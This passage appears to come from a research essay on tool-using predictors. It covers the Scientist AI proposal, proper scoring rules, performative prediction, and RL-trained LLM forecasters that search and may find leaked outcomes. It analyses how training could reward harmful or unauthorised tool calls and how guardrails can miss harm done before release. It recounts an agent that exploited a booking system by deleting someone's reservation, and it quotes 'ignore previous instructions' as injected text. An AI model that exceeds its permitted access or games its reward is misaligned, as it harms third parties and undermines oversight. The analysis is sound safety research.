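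The paper does not cover the design of a tool-using Scientist AI agent, so these conditions are only an outline. It also warns that training the Predictor itself through interaction and downstream feedback would bring back the pressures that the Scientist AI design is meant to remove.

The arrangement works best with a short, hand-written scaffold. Suppose the weather office's list of permitted tools includes the public feed but not the neighbour's station. The scaffold reads the feed, adds "the feed returned 'rain'" to the context and asks the Predictor for the probability of rain, which is 0.794. No training run taught a network to choose the feed or rewarded a break-in. A hidden agent in the Predictor would have no email account to send messages from. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", they enter the context as a record that the page contained those words.

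LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the same division, in which separate, auditable code handles searching and tool use. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the general reason for it in *The Scientist AI*. They argue that agency depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (what a system is able to do), and they aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Tools add affordances, and the scaffold keeps them away from the trained part of the system.

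Difficulties arise when the tools have side effects or a learned component selects the calls. The objections below are inferences from the paper's definitions, and Bengio and colleagues do not raise them there.

### When success means a better J

If only improvements in J count as success for the selector, then it is being trained on another final-answer criterion. Idle, interchangeable and rewarded calls therefore all reappear, now made by the selector instead of the Predictor.

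The calls that earn a reward do change. J's target is the posterior on a fixed dataset, so the calls that reduce J are mostly computations. On a question like the Riemann hypothesis, a selector trained to improve J would therefore benefit from acquiring hardware, as in Bostrom's example. The appendix also gives no method for measuring the improvement. The exact posterior usually can't be computed, so developers would have to train the selector on an estimate, and it might learn calls that improve the estimate without improving the answer.

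Bengio and colleagues can reply that J need not be the only criterion. Their rule on audited selection already allows the scaffold to use estimates of harm, and the scaffold could limit the selector to a fixed set of safe tools. Training could also penalize the selector for harmful calls, though this may conflict with consequence-invariance. They can also point out that selecting for better J favors a harmful call, such as wiping the farmer's records, only if the call leads to a better answer.

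### New evidence is a new query

The requirement that a call reduce error on the current query seems, by inference, to exclude most searches. Read literally, it allows a call to a calculator but not one to a weather feed. Reading the feed changes the correct probability of rain only by adding the reading to the context, which makes a new query. A perfect Predictor makes no error on either query, so reading the feed cannot reduce its error.

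Bengio and colleagues clearly intend something broader, since the same appendix mentions search and database lookups as ways to gather information. They could say that the scaffold decides, under audited criteria, to replace the user's query with a better-informed one, and that the error condition applies to the new query. The decision to look something up would then need its own measure of success, which cannot be an improvement in J.

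In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed such a measure. They described a network that generates scientific experiments and samples them with a probability that rises with their expected information gain, the amount by which they should reduce uncertainty about competing theories. For the rain forecaster, a measure of this kind improves on the final-answer loss by giving no credit for running the sprinklers. But it does give credit for breaking into a station with its own sensors. If the station only relays the feed, a generator that samples by gain alone should choose the break-in as often as the feed.

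The 2025 paper protects against this by using the Scientist AI as a guardrail on the generator and having humans carry out or simulate the chosen experiments. Bengio and colleagues also warned that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information gain, and proposed excluding such hacking from an experiment's scope. An automatic scaffold removes the human step, which leaves more for the guardrail to catch.

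The choice of what to look up can also steer a reader, even when no reported number is wrong. Suppose a farmer covers the hay whenever the forecast exceeds one half. If the scaffold never reads the feed, the report is always 0.3 and the farmer never covers the hay. If it reads the feed every day, the report exceeds one half on 34% of days, and the farmer covers the hay on those days. The reports are honest and average 0.3 under both policies. A written rule for when to read the feed deals with this fairly well because an auditor can inspect it in advance. A learned selector that makes a new decision each day is harder to audit.

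### Memory outside the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that feeding the AI's own outputs and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent, and that they wanted to avoid this when using it non-agentically. A tool loop comes close to this kind of feedback. The result of one call goes into the context of the next query, and if the Predictor's answer influences the next call, the loop carries both outputs and observations forward. The Predictor remains stateless, but the trace acts as the system's memory. This connection between the two papers is again an inference.

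In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not. In return, they get a plain-text memory that, unlike hidden state in a network's weights or activations, an auditor can read and the scaffold can erase after each question.

Memory can also build up more slowly, through training data. The 2025 paper relied on isolation, meaning that the model adjusted only its own parameters to fit a static dataset. The 2026 paper keeps the dataset fixed within a training run but lets later runs include records of what happened after deployment, which could include tool results. The safety case also assumes that nobody selects the data to steer the Predictor. If a learned selector determines what the system looks up, that assumption depends partly on the selector. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current run gives no reward for manipulating future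 data. This removes the incentive to do so, but the selector's unintended biases could still skew the next dataset.

### Harm done before release

The definition of a dangerous Predictor compares a deployment that releases answers with one that releases none, so it does not count harm from a tool call made before release. Suppose a call raises the chance of H from 1% to 20%, and the number the scaffold would then release is harmless. The chance of H is 20% whether or not the scaffold releases the number, so the increase in log-odds is zero and the guardrail allows the release. Even if the guardrail withheld the answer, the call would already have had its effect.

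A 2026 case shows how a simple question can lead to this. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not. This was an ordinary agent, not a Scientist AI, but withholding its answer would not have restored the reservation.

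The obvious response is to run the guardrail before each tool call as well as before releasing an answer. The 2026 safety paper allows for this, since Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrail as predicting the harm from candidate actions, including releasing an answer. However, their formal definitions and theorem cover only release. In the July press release, LawZero likewise describes a guardrail that withholds answers. LawZero also says that the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor is outside the paper's argument and is a subject of current research.

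### Tool calls and flat directions

The claim that dangerous Predictors are rare comes from a geometric argument. The ways a Predictor can depart from the posterior, at a given loss, are represented as directions in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Only a few of these directions contribute to a particular harm. In the simplest case that Bengio and colleagues analyse, every direction is equally likely, and a Predictor is dangerous if a large enough share of its squared deviation lies in the harmful directions. With 10 harmful directions out of 1,000, the average share is 1%, and the chance that it reaches 10% is below about 4 × 10⁻³² by their formula.

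They warn that this estimate weakens if the harmful directions are flat, meaning that a Predictor can change a great deal along them with little effect on J. A typical Predictor might then have a much larger share of its deviation in harmful directions. If the average share in the example rose to 10%, the same formula would give a bound of 1, which rules nothing out.

By definition, the loss is perfectly flat with respect to free tool calls. The theorem does not cover these calls, because it defines a Predictor as only a table of numbers. Extending it to a system whose weights also choose the calls would require adding dimensions for those choices, and the loss would not penalize movement along the free ones. Bengio and colleagues do not apply their warning to tools, but it seems to fit free calls closely.

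Even where the loss is flat, harmful calls could be rare, because most of what a randomly initialized network might send to a tool would do nothing. But they may be far more common than 10,000 coordinated errors. If one email is enough to cause the harm, and one system in a hundred would send it, the harmful fraction is 10⁻², compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the coordinated errors. The risk also depends on how the network is initialized. Bengio and colleagues do not initialize the Predictor from a pretrained language model, but the appendix sets no such limit for a learned selector, and a selector built from such a model might already be able to write a persuasive email or break into a server.

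Rewarded calls mainly affect the other factor, C_bad. The argument that C_bad is small depends on training not systematically favouring dangerous systems. If hijacking servers improves J and the selector trains on improvements in J, training tends to favour systems that hijack servers, even though no one rewarded the harm itself.

The best reply is probably to keep the choice of calls out of the learned weights. The scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability of each feed reading and the chance of rain given that reading, calculate the value of reading the feed (0.316 nats), and follow a written rule that never breaks a tie in favour of unauthorised access. The Predictor could then distort the choice only by giving wrong numbers, which J penalizes. The scaffold can do this for five tools, but there are too many possible experiments to enumerate, which is why Bengio and colleagues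 proposed a learned generator in 2025.

### Checking calls before they run

By September 2026, Bengio was describing a version of Scientist AI that does check actions in advance. In Lu and Bengio's proposed architecture, a scaffold plans and suggests actions, and a separate software layer, the harness, controls the tools, permissions and network connections. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of any consequential action beforehand. If the scaffold suggests installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service and to introduce a new weakness. The harness can then allow the patch, request a revised plan, pass the decision to a human or switch to a safer fallback.

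This answers much of the objection about harm before release. The scaffold can compare the log-odds of H with and without the call, as the guardrail does for releases. A harmful call then gets through only if the Predictor underestimates the harm, and an underestimate is a wrong entry in the table. The sparsity argument could apply again, provided training covers enough questions about calls. Lu and Bengio's paper briefly describes an architecture and does not extend the theorem in this way.

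Such an extension would still have trouble with harm from a single call, which can happen without many errors or a very large one. One moderately wrong estimate might be enough to let through a command that deletes a database. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the scaffold makes 50 calls, each raising the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the increases add up, they total almost 5, which would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognize the same problem for releases and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but they leave the details to future work.

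The check also requires the scaffold to have a conservative default for each kind of action, because blocking a call isn't always safe. Declining to install a patch, for example, leaves the vulnerability open. Withholding an answer usually leaves things as they were, and Bengio and colleagues assume this in their analysis. Someone must also decide which actions are consequential enough to check. Cancelling a gym reservation is a routine request to a booking system, so a filter for unusual commands alone would probably have missed it.

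Lu and Bengio supplement the Predictor with conventional software controls, independent verification, and monitoring that receives a copy of each tool call through a one-way channel, so the agent cannot interfere with the monitoring. Some of these controls work even when the Predictor is wrong. For example, if the harness gives the scaffold no network route to the neighbour's weather station, the scaffold cannot break into it, however badly the Predictor underestimates the harm.

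## Human forecasters who are paid for accuracy and can act

A company that asks its own engineers when a product will ship can't cut them off from the product the way a weather office can cut a program's network connection. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked at changing how forecasters are paid. McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules avoided the problem by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event", as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

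Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, dropped the assumption that forecasters cannot affect what they predict. They warned that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may reward sabotage. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes their model as one in which the forecaster reports first and can then act to change the probabilities. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes the payer as preferring some outcomes to others but only able to observe what happens and pay accordingly. Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives no incentive for undesirable actions ("principal" is economists' term for the payer).

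### Paying an engineer to forecast a launch

Suppose a company pays an engineer 100 × (1 − (y − q)²) dollars for reporting a probability q that a product will launch on time, where y is 1 if it does and 0 if it is late. The payment falls as the Brier score, (y − q)², rises. The engineer believes the chance is 0.3. If she reports that, she gets $51 for an on-time launch and $91 for a late one, or $79 on average. After reporting 0.3, she gains an expected $4 for every ten percentage points she takes off the chance of an on-time launch. If she plans ahead, she can report 0, make sure the launch is late and collect $100.

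Removing this incentive for a yes-or-no event requires paying the engineer at least as much for the outcome the company prefers as for the other one, whatever she reports. Sabotage after reporting then cannot raise her expected pay. Sabotage before reporting doesn't help either, because she could have given the same report, left the launch alone and expected at least as much.

The Brier payment fails this condition for every report q below one half. The on-time payment minus the late payment is 100(2q − 1), which is −$100 at a report of 0. A $100 bonus for an on-time launch changes the difference to 200q, which is never negative. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting still maximizes the expected payment. No finite bonus can fix the logarithmic score for every report, because the difference between its two payments falls without limit as the report approaches 0.

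The bonus raises the engineer's expected pay from $79 to $109. If she believed the chance was 0.8, it would rise from $84 to $164. No cheaper scheme meets the condition while keeping the same penalty for every misreport and never charging her.

Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't principal-aligned. For example, in a market scoring rule, a common way to run a prediction market, each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The intermediate scores cancel, so if the market opens at 0.5 and uses the Brier payment above, the company pays at most $25 in total, however many people trade. But a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0 gains $25 if the launch is late and loses $75 if it is on time. That $100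 difference is an incentive to delay the launch, and removing it takes a $100 bonus. Every engineer in that position needs one, so ten engineers would require $1,000 in bonuses.

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study a market without such bonuses in which traders also decide the outcome. Two traders with private information trade in turn and then vote, and the average vote settles the market. A trader who has pushed the price down always does better by voting for the low outcome, whatever she privately believes. Under a quadratic rule, if the second trader is likely enough to take part, the first moves the price from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75, which leaves him just enough profit to go along with her. He then moves the price the rest of the way to 0 or 1 and both vote for that outcome, so the final forecast is perfect but his vote reveals nothing about what he knew.

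### What an aligned payment leaves out

With the bonus, the engineer earns more from an on-time launch whenever she reports a probability above 0, so she might skip safety tests to meet the date. A scheme that paid the same for both outcomes at every report would remove this incentive, but it can only be proper if it pays a flat fee, which gives her no reason to be accurate. A strictly proper rule can pay the same for both outcomes at one report at most, which is 0.5 for the Brier payment.

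With three or more outcomes, the condition also reduces how much information the company can elicit. Suppose an on-time launch is worth 2 to the company, a late one 1 and a cancelled one 0, and the engineer could shift probability between any of them. To rule out every harmful shift, the payments after each report must rise linearly with those values. For any given report, her expected pay then depends only on the expected value to the company under her beliefs. "Certainly late" and "half on time, half cancelled" both have an expected value of 1, so she loses nothing by reporting one when she believes the other. A principal-aligned rule in this setting can therefore be proper but cannot be strictly proper. Shi and colleagues also analyse forecasters with a restricted set of actions, and find a wider range of aligned rules for them.

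The points above concern actions that change the predicted event. An engineer might instead read a colleague's private email to improve her forecast of a launch date. This doesn't change the date, and her accuracy bonus doesn't discourage it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes the forecast is itself the action, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers rush to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such predictions performative in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If f(q) is the probability of a run once the newspaper has published the forecast q, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(q) = q, so it is still accurate after everyone has read it.

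A strictly proper scoring rule does not generally lead a forecaster to a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces. Suppose publishing a forecast of 0.7 makes the chance of a run 0.7, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 2.5 points. The honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.210 (lower is better). Publishing 0.8 raises the chance to 0.725 and gives an expected score of 0.205, the lowest of any forecast. The exaggerated forecast is less accurate, but it scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected score by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

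Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under any strictly proper rule, even when the forecast's influence is weak enough that only one fixed point exists. They also show that if the influence is drawn at random under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

The error is still bounded. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report q and the true probability f(q) is at most the slope of f at q times the distance from q to one half. In the example, this bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is exactly the gap between 0.8 and 0.725. The error is therefore small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome, and zero when it has no influence.

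However, a small error does not prevent a bad outcome. In one of their examples, the newspaper's forecast has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their formula for f implies that the best report under the Brier score, where lower is better, is that a run is certain. That report makes the chance of a run 0.946, for a score of 0.054, while the accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.090. The forecaster therefore scores better by helping to cause a run than by accurately forecasting a 0.1 chance of one.

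Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For two outcomes, a payer who knows a cap on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired, but accuracy must then matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that for three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as desired. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes under the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10.

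Other researchers change the setup. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers a decision-maker who relies on forecasts of each option's outcome. A single forecaster gains by steering the decision-maker towards predictable options. Hudson shows that scoring several forecasters against each other in a zero-sum competition eliminates this incentive.

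Oesterheld and colleagues also describe procedures that ignore the forecast's influence when choosing the next forecast. The newspaper could publish a forecast, observe how often runs follow, publish that frequency next time and repeat. In the three-point example, the forecast settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines how likely the bank is to suffer a run.

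### Paying for evidence

Forecasters can also act to learn more. Suppose the public weather feed from the earlier example now costs $20, and a human forecaster receives the same Brier payment for predicting rain. The feed would raise her expected payment from $79.00 to $91.60. She doesn't buy it, because the $12.60 gain is less than the $20 price.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, ask which proper scoring rule gives the largest gain from learning when payments must stay within a fixed range. Without a limit, the payer could increase the gain by scaling up the payments. For a yes-or-no event, the best rule makes the forecaster's expected pay V-shaped, lowest at the prior probability and rising in a straight line on either side.

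With a prior of 0.3 and payments between $0 and $100, one such rule pays $100 for rain and nothing for a dry day if the forecaster reports more than 0.3. If she reports less, it pays $42.86 for a dry day and nothing for rain. Without the feed, she expects $30 whichever she reports. With it she expects $54, so the feed is now worth $24 to her and she buys it.

The V-shaped rule rewards learning by ignoring fine distinctions between reports. It pays the same for reports of 0.4 and 0.9, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely weakening the reward for learning. They also show that the Brier rule can be far from optimal in a particular setting, but is within a constant factor of the best single rule for a payer who doesn't know the setting. Forecasters who gather evidence over time, as a predictor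 making several tool calls does, may need different rules. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that the best rule for them can involve more than paying for a correct guess of the outcome.

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2021), Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg study evidence that comes in small units. In their model, as described in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster predicts tomorrow's flip of a biased coin. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. They define an "incentivization index" that measures the error in her prediction under each scoring rule, and find the rule that minimizes it.

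A rough calculation shows that the payment rule affects how many coin flips are worth buying to estimate p, the probability of heads. After n flips, the remaining uncertainty about p has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. If each flip costs a hundredth of a cent and the Brier payment is at most $1, a forecaster should stop after about 50 flips for a fair coin and 30 for one that lands heads 10% of the time. A logarithmic payment scaled to give 50 flips for the fair coin also gives 50 for the biased coin, because it penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules each encourage learning best in different scenarios.

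These rules pay for how much the forecaster learns and ignore how she learns it. Suppose she could get the same reading by breaking into the farm's relaying station, which would take $5 worth of effort. Then her options compare as follows:

| Way to get the reading | Her cost | Net gain, Brier payment | Net gain, V-shaped payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to the feed | $20 | −$7.40 | $4.00 |
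| Break into the station | $5 | $7.60 | $19.00 |

If money is all she cares about, she breaks in under both rules. The V-shaped rule makes the subscription worth buying, but the break-in still nets her $15 more. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) states the general condition that a forecaster acquires information if its cost to her is below the gain in pay, adjusted for her attitude to risk. That cost doesn't include the farmer's losses.

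### From a paid forecaster to a trained predictor

The calculations of which reports and actions score best also apply to a trained predictor, because they use only the score. They don't show whether training finds those actions.

A developer can reproduce the launch bonus in training by subtracting a constant from the loss whenever the preferred outcome occurs. No money changes hands, so the overpayment result is not an obstacle. But training would then reward any tool call that brings about the preferred outcome. With a large enough bonus for dry days, training would stop rewarding the rain forecaster for running the sprinklers and start rewarding it for covering the gauge. Training on past outcomes avoids both incentives, because tool calls cannot change those outcomes.

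The results on performative prediction depend on how training works. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly assume an expert who knows f and picks the report with the best expected score. Training could produce similar behaviour if the predictor makes different reports, each is scored against the outcome it influenced, and those that score well are reinforced. In the single-bank example, that would push the predictor towards 0.8. Training that adjusts the report to match recorded outcomes, as if they were fixed data, pushes it towards 0.7.

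The results on effort assume that evidence has a cost. A final-answer loss doesn't penalize tool calls, so with ideal training a V-shaped rule loses its advantage. If developers add a penalty for each call, the coin-flip calculation applies with that penalty in place of the cost per flip. Real training is also noisy, so the predictor may still learn to use a call sooner under a rule that makes the call more valuable.

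Other results depend on the forecaster wanting the payment and planning how to get it. The engineer can read her contract and think of an untried way to delay the launch. Each colluding trader has to work out what the other will do. A predictor shaped by its scores may not plan this way.

People also have reasons to hold back that the models leave out. The engineer may care about her colleagues, and the weather forecaster may fear prosecution for the break-in. A developer can't assume that a predictor has similar restraints, because a final-answer loss doesn't create them.

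## Predictors with search that can find the recorded answer

The existing systems closest to the rain forecaster are language models trained to forecast news events. Many of the training questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on whether something will happen. The site records how each question turned out, and its prices give a crowd forecast for comparison. At first, researchers gave the model a fixed set of news. In 2026 several groups let the model run its own searches but still scored little besides its final probability.

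### How training on outcomes works

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning and reported a probability p. Its reward was −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score, where y is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), or −1 if it gave no valid probability.

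Reinforcement learning turns such rewards into changes in the model. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each. It then makes everything the model wrote in the above-average attempts more likely, and everything in the below-average ones less likely. Suppose the rain forecaster makes four attempts at a question about a day when it did rain:

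| Attempt | Report | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no calls | 0.30 | −0.490 | −0.345 |
| Read the feed | 0.79 | −0.044 | +0.100 |
| Read the feed and email a newspaper | 0.79 | −0.044 | +0.100 |
| Find the recorded outcome | 1.00 | 0 | +0.145 |

GRPO credits the whole attempt, so it reinforces sending the email as much as reading the feed. Here it equally reinforces the attempt that read the feed and sent no email, so the two balance. If the only attempt to read the feed had also sent the email, training would have reinforced the email by luck. For an idle call, these accidents cancel on average, but they may not cancel in a finite training run. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about which search or reasoning step helped.

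Standard GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues found that this encourages overconfidence. With the division and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the distortion. In large groups, the division pulls reports towards a target found by dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.8 and the reports cluster tightly around 0.8. Small differences between reports change the Brier score four times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, so the target is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.94, the same calculation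 gives a target of about 0.98, and so on towards certainty. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but training on it this way pulls reports away from the true probability.

A small change to the score can have a similar effect. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so developers may cap it by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye and colleagues show that the capped rule isn't proper. For example, a forecaster whose estimate for an event is 0.0005 gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

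Even intact scoring rules with the same ideal answer can produce different forecasters in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five such rules using the same model, data and amount of training. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score got the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

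Turtel and colleagues' best system averaged seven forecasts from a model trained with a related algorithm on 100,000 extra machine-generated questions. It scored 0.190 on 1,265 test questions, against 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. The larger training runs also penalized gibberish, non-English passages and missing explanations. The original safety argument fits this case best because the model made no searches and output only its reasoning and a number.

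### Letting the model choose its searches

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions whose answers don't exist yet. Each evening the system poses about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall in a given range. The model searches the live web and reports a probability. A day later the system looks up what happened and computes the negative Brier score. It discarded the questions whose outcomes it could not retrieve, which were 35.65% on average. The model has to search at least once, but nothing else scores its queries. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training.

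As with the rain gauge, asking about tomorrow prevents leaks but brings back the incentive to change the outcome. That incentive hardly matters when the only tool is a search engine, which can't change the temperature in Dallas. It would matter more for a model that could post messages or place trades.

In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts past questions using live search, with filters meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. The model has up to ten turns, in which it can run three web searches, read pages and pull financial data. The reward does not depend on what the model searched for. It is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's final probability and y is the outcome, or 0.55 if the model never submits a probability.

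Even so, search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question during training. Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model repeats itself less after a search comes back empty or filtered. Those repeats look like idle calls, which the Brier score alone does not penalize. But the model has only ten turns, and before training it failed to submit an answer on 21% of questions. Each failure scored 0.55, while answering 0.5 would have scored 0.75. The turn limit may therefore have indirectly discouraged searching.

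The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 held-out questions, where lower is better, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Afifi and colleagues report that it beat every frontier model they tested, but answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.250. They deliberately made the question set hard by keeping only questions that the market priced between 0.10 and 0.90.

Seeing the market price helped far more than better searching. Hiding the price worsened Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the frontier models and by about 0.04 for the smaller model, several times any training effect that Afifi and colleagues measured. These differences directly estimate the value of a call. Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training so that the model would have to rely on research and its own prior knowledge. Han and colleagues do not exclude market sites, so their training may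 partly reward looking up and copying what the crowd thinks, which legitimately lowers the loss but isn't the skill they wanted to train.

Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet replaces the live web with a stored collection of news articles. The model can make up to 200 tool calls per forecast to search the collection, read articles and run Python in a sandbox without network access. The environment follows *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which allows 400 calls in its own tests. The reward is the negative Brier score plus penalties for badly formatted output. The only penalty related to tools is for calling one that doesn't exist, so a call to a real tool isn't penalized, whatever it contains.

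| System | Who chose the searches | Source of the evidence | What scored the searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | The developers' pipeline | Headlines from before the forecast date | Nothing |
| Han and colleagues | The model | Live web, before the event | Nothing, beyond requiring one search |
| Afifi and colleagues | The model | Live web, filtered by date | Nothing |
| Ye and colleagues | The model | Stored news, limited by date | Only whether the tool's name was valid |

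Han and colleagues mention a rival system from UniPat AI that does reward steps, by grading them against a rubric. They object that such rewards leave a gap between what training measures and what the forecaster is for.

### What the final score taught about searching

Training lowered AlphaBet's Brier score on 230 held-out events from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

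To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not gathering all the relevant evidence available by the forecast date. The reporting gap is the loss from reporting the wrong probability for the evidence it gathered. For the rain forecaster, suppose the public feed is the only permitted evidence. Reporting 0.3 without reading the feed gives a Brier score of 0.210 instead of 0.084, an information gap of 0.126. Reading the feed but making the earlier arithmetic mistake gives 0.090, a reporting gap of 0.006.

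Ye and colleagues then saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found, and gave both sets to several models with no tools. All of these models forecast better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Training on the final-answer score therefore improved the choice of searches, but most of the gain came from better use of the evidence.

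Training can also change how much a model searches even if the model never searches during training. Ye and colleagues retrained the same base model with the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which supplies a fixed set of passages with each question, so the training involved no tool calls. When they later gave this model the search tools, it made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the base model.

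### How later information gets past a date limit

Training on past questions works only if the model has no access to what happened next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that the date limits in ordinary search engines don't ensure this. A page may change but keep its original publication date, an old article may appear beside a new comment or sidebar, and sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to January through September of that year. One result dated January highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

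Ranking can also leak information about later events, even if every page returned predates the cutoff and a filter that checks each page for later facts would remove nothing. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events caused this ranking, but they can't prove it.

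Filters can also make a forecaster's score overstate its ability. Suppose an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. Removing the corrected article stops the answer from leaking, but it also means the forecaster doesn't see the misleading version it would have found at the time.

Some leaks need no search. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher uses the question in 2025 because it has already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. In a third dataset, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.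 A model's knowledge may also extend past its stated training cutoff.

Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove forecasting test questions whose headlines contained later information. They describe this as an extra step for the test set, so some leaked headlines may have remained in the training data. These could have taught the model to trust headlines too much, but not to search for leaks, because it did not control the searches.

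Afifi and colleagues' model controls its searches, so it could learn to use gaps in the filter. The filter's three layers block prediction-market sites, remove pages and lines with dates after the cutoff, and use Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to check whether each remaining result reveals the outcome. Haiku made no mistakes on their labelled test cases, but ordinary test cases may be easier than the pages a model would find after thousands of attempts in which it was rewarded for getting the answer.

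The results suggest that few answers leaked. If the trained model had found the outcome on 10% of the test questions and reported it with certainty, its score on the rest would have had to average 0.282 for its overall score to be 0.254, and 0.282 is considerably worse than the score for always answering 0.5. We might also expect a model that had learned to look for leaked answers to search more, but this one searched less.

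AlphaBet's stored articles don't change the way live pages do. The model that ranks them dates from June 2025, before the first forecast date in August, so it can't reflect later events. The articles' dates are probably the weakest point, because they come mostly from the pages' own metadata. If a publisher updated an article before the crawler saved it, the article could still carry an earlier date.

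Ye and colleagues' division into two gaps assumes that no outcome leaks through the evidence. If the rain forecaster finds the recorded outcome in the archive, its Brier score is 0, which is 0.084 better than the permitted evidence allows. The information gap would then have to be negative, which is impossible under a strictly proper scoring rule. The experiment with swapped articles has the same limitation, because a leaked article would help every reader just as a relevant one does.

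### How often search agents find the answer

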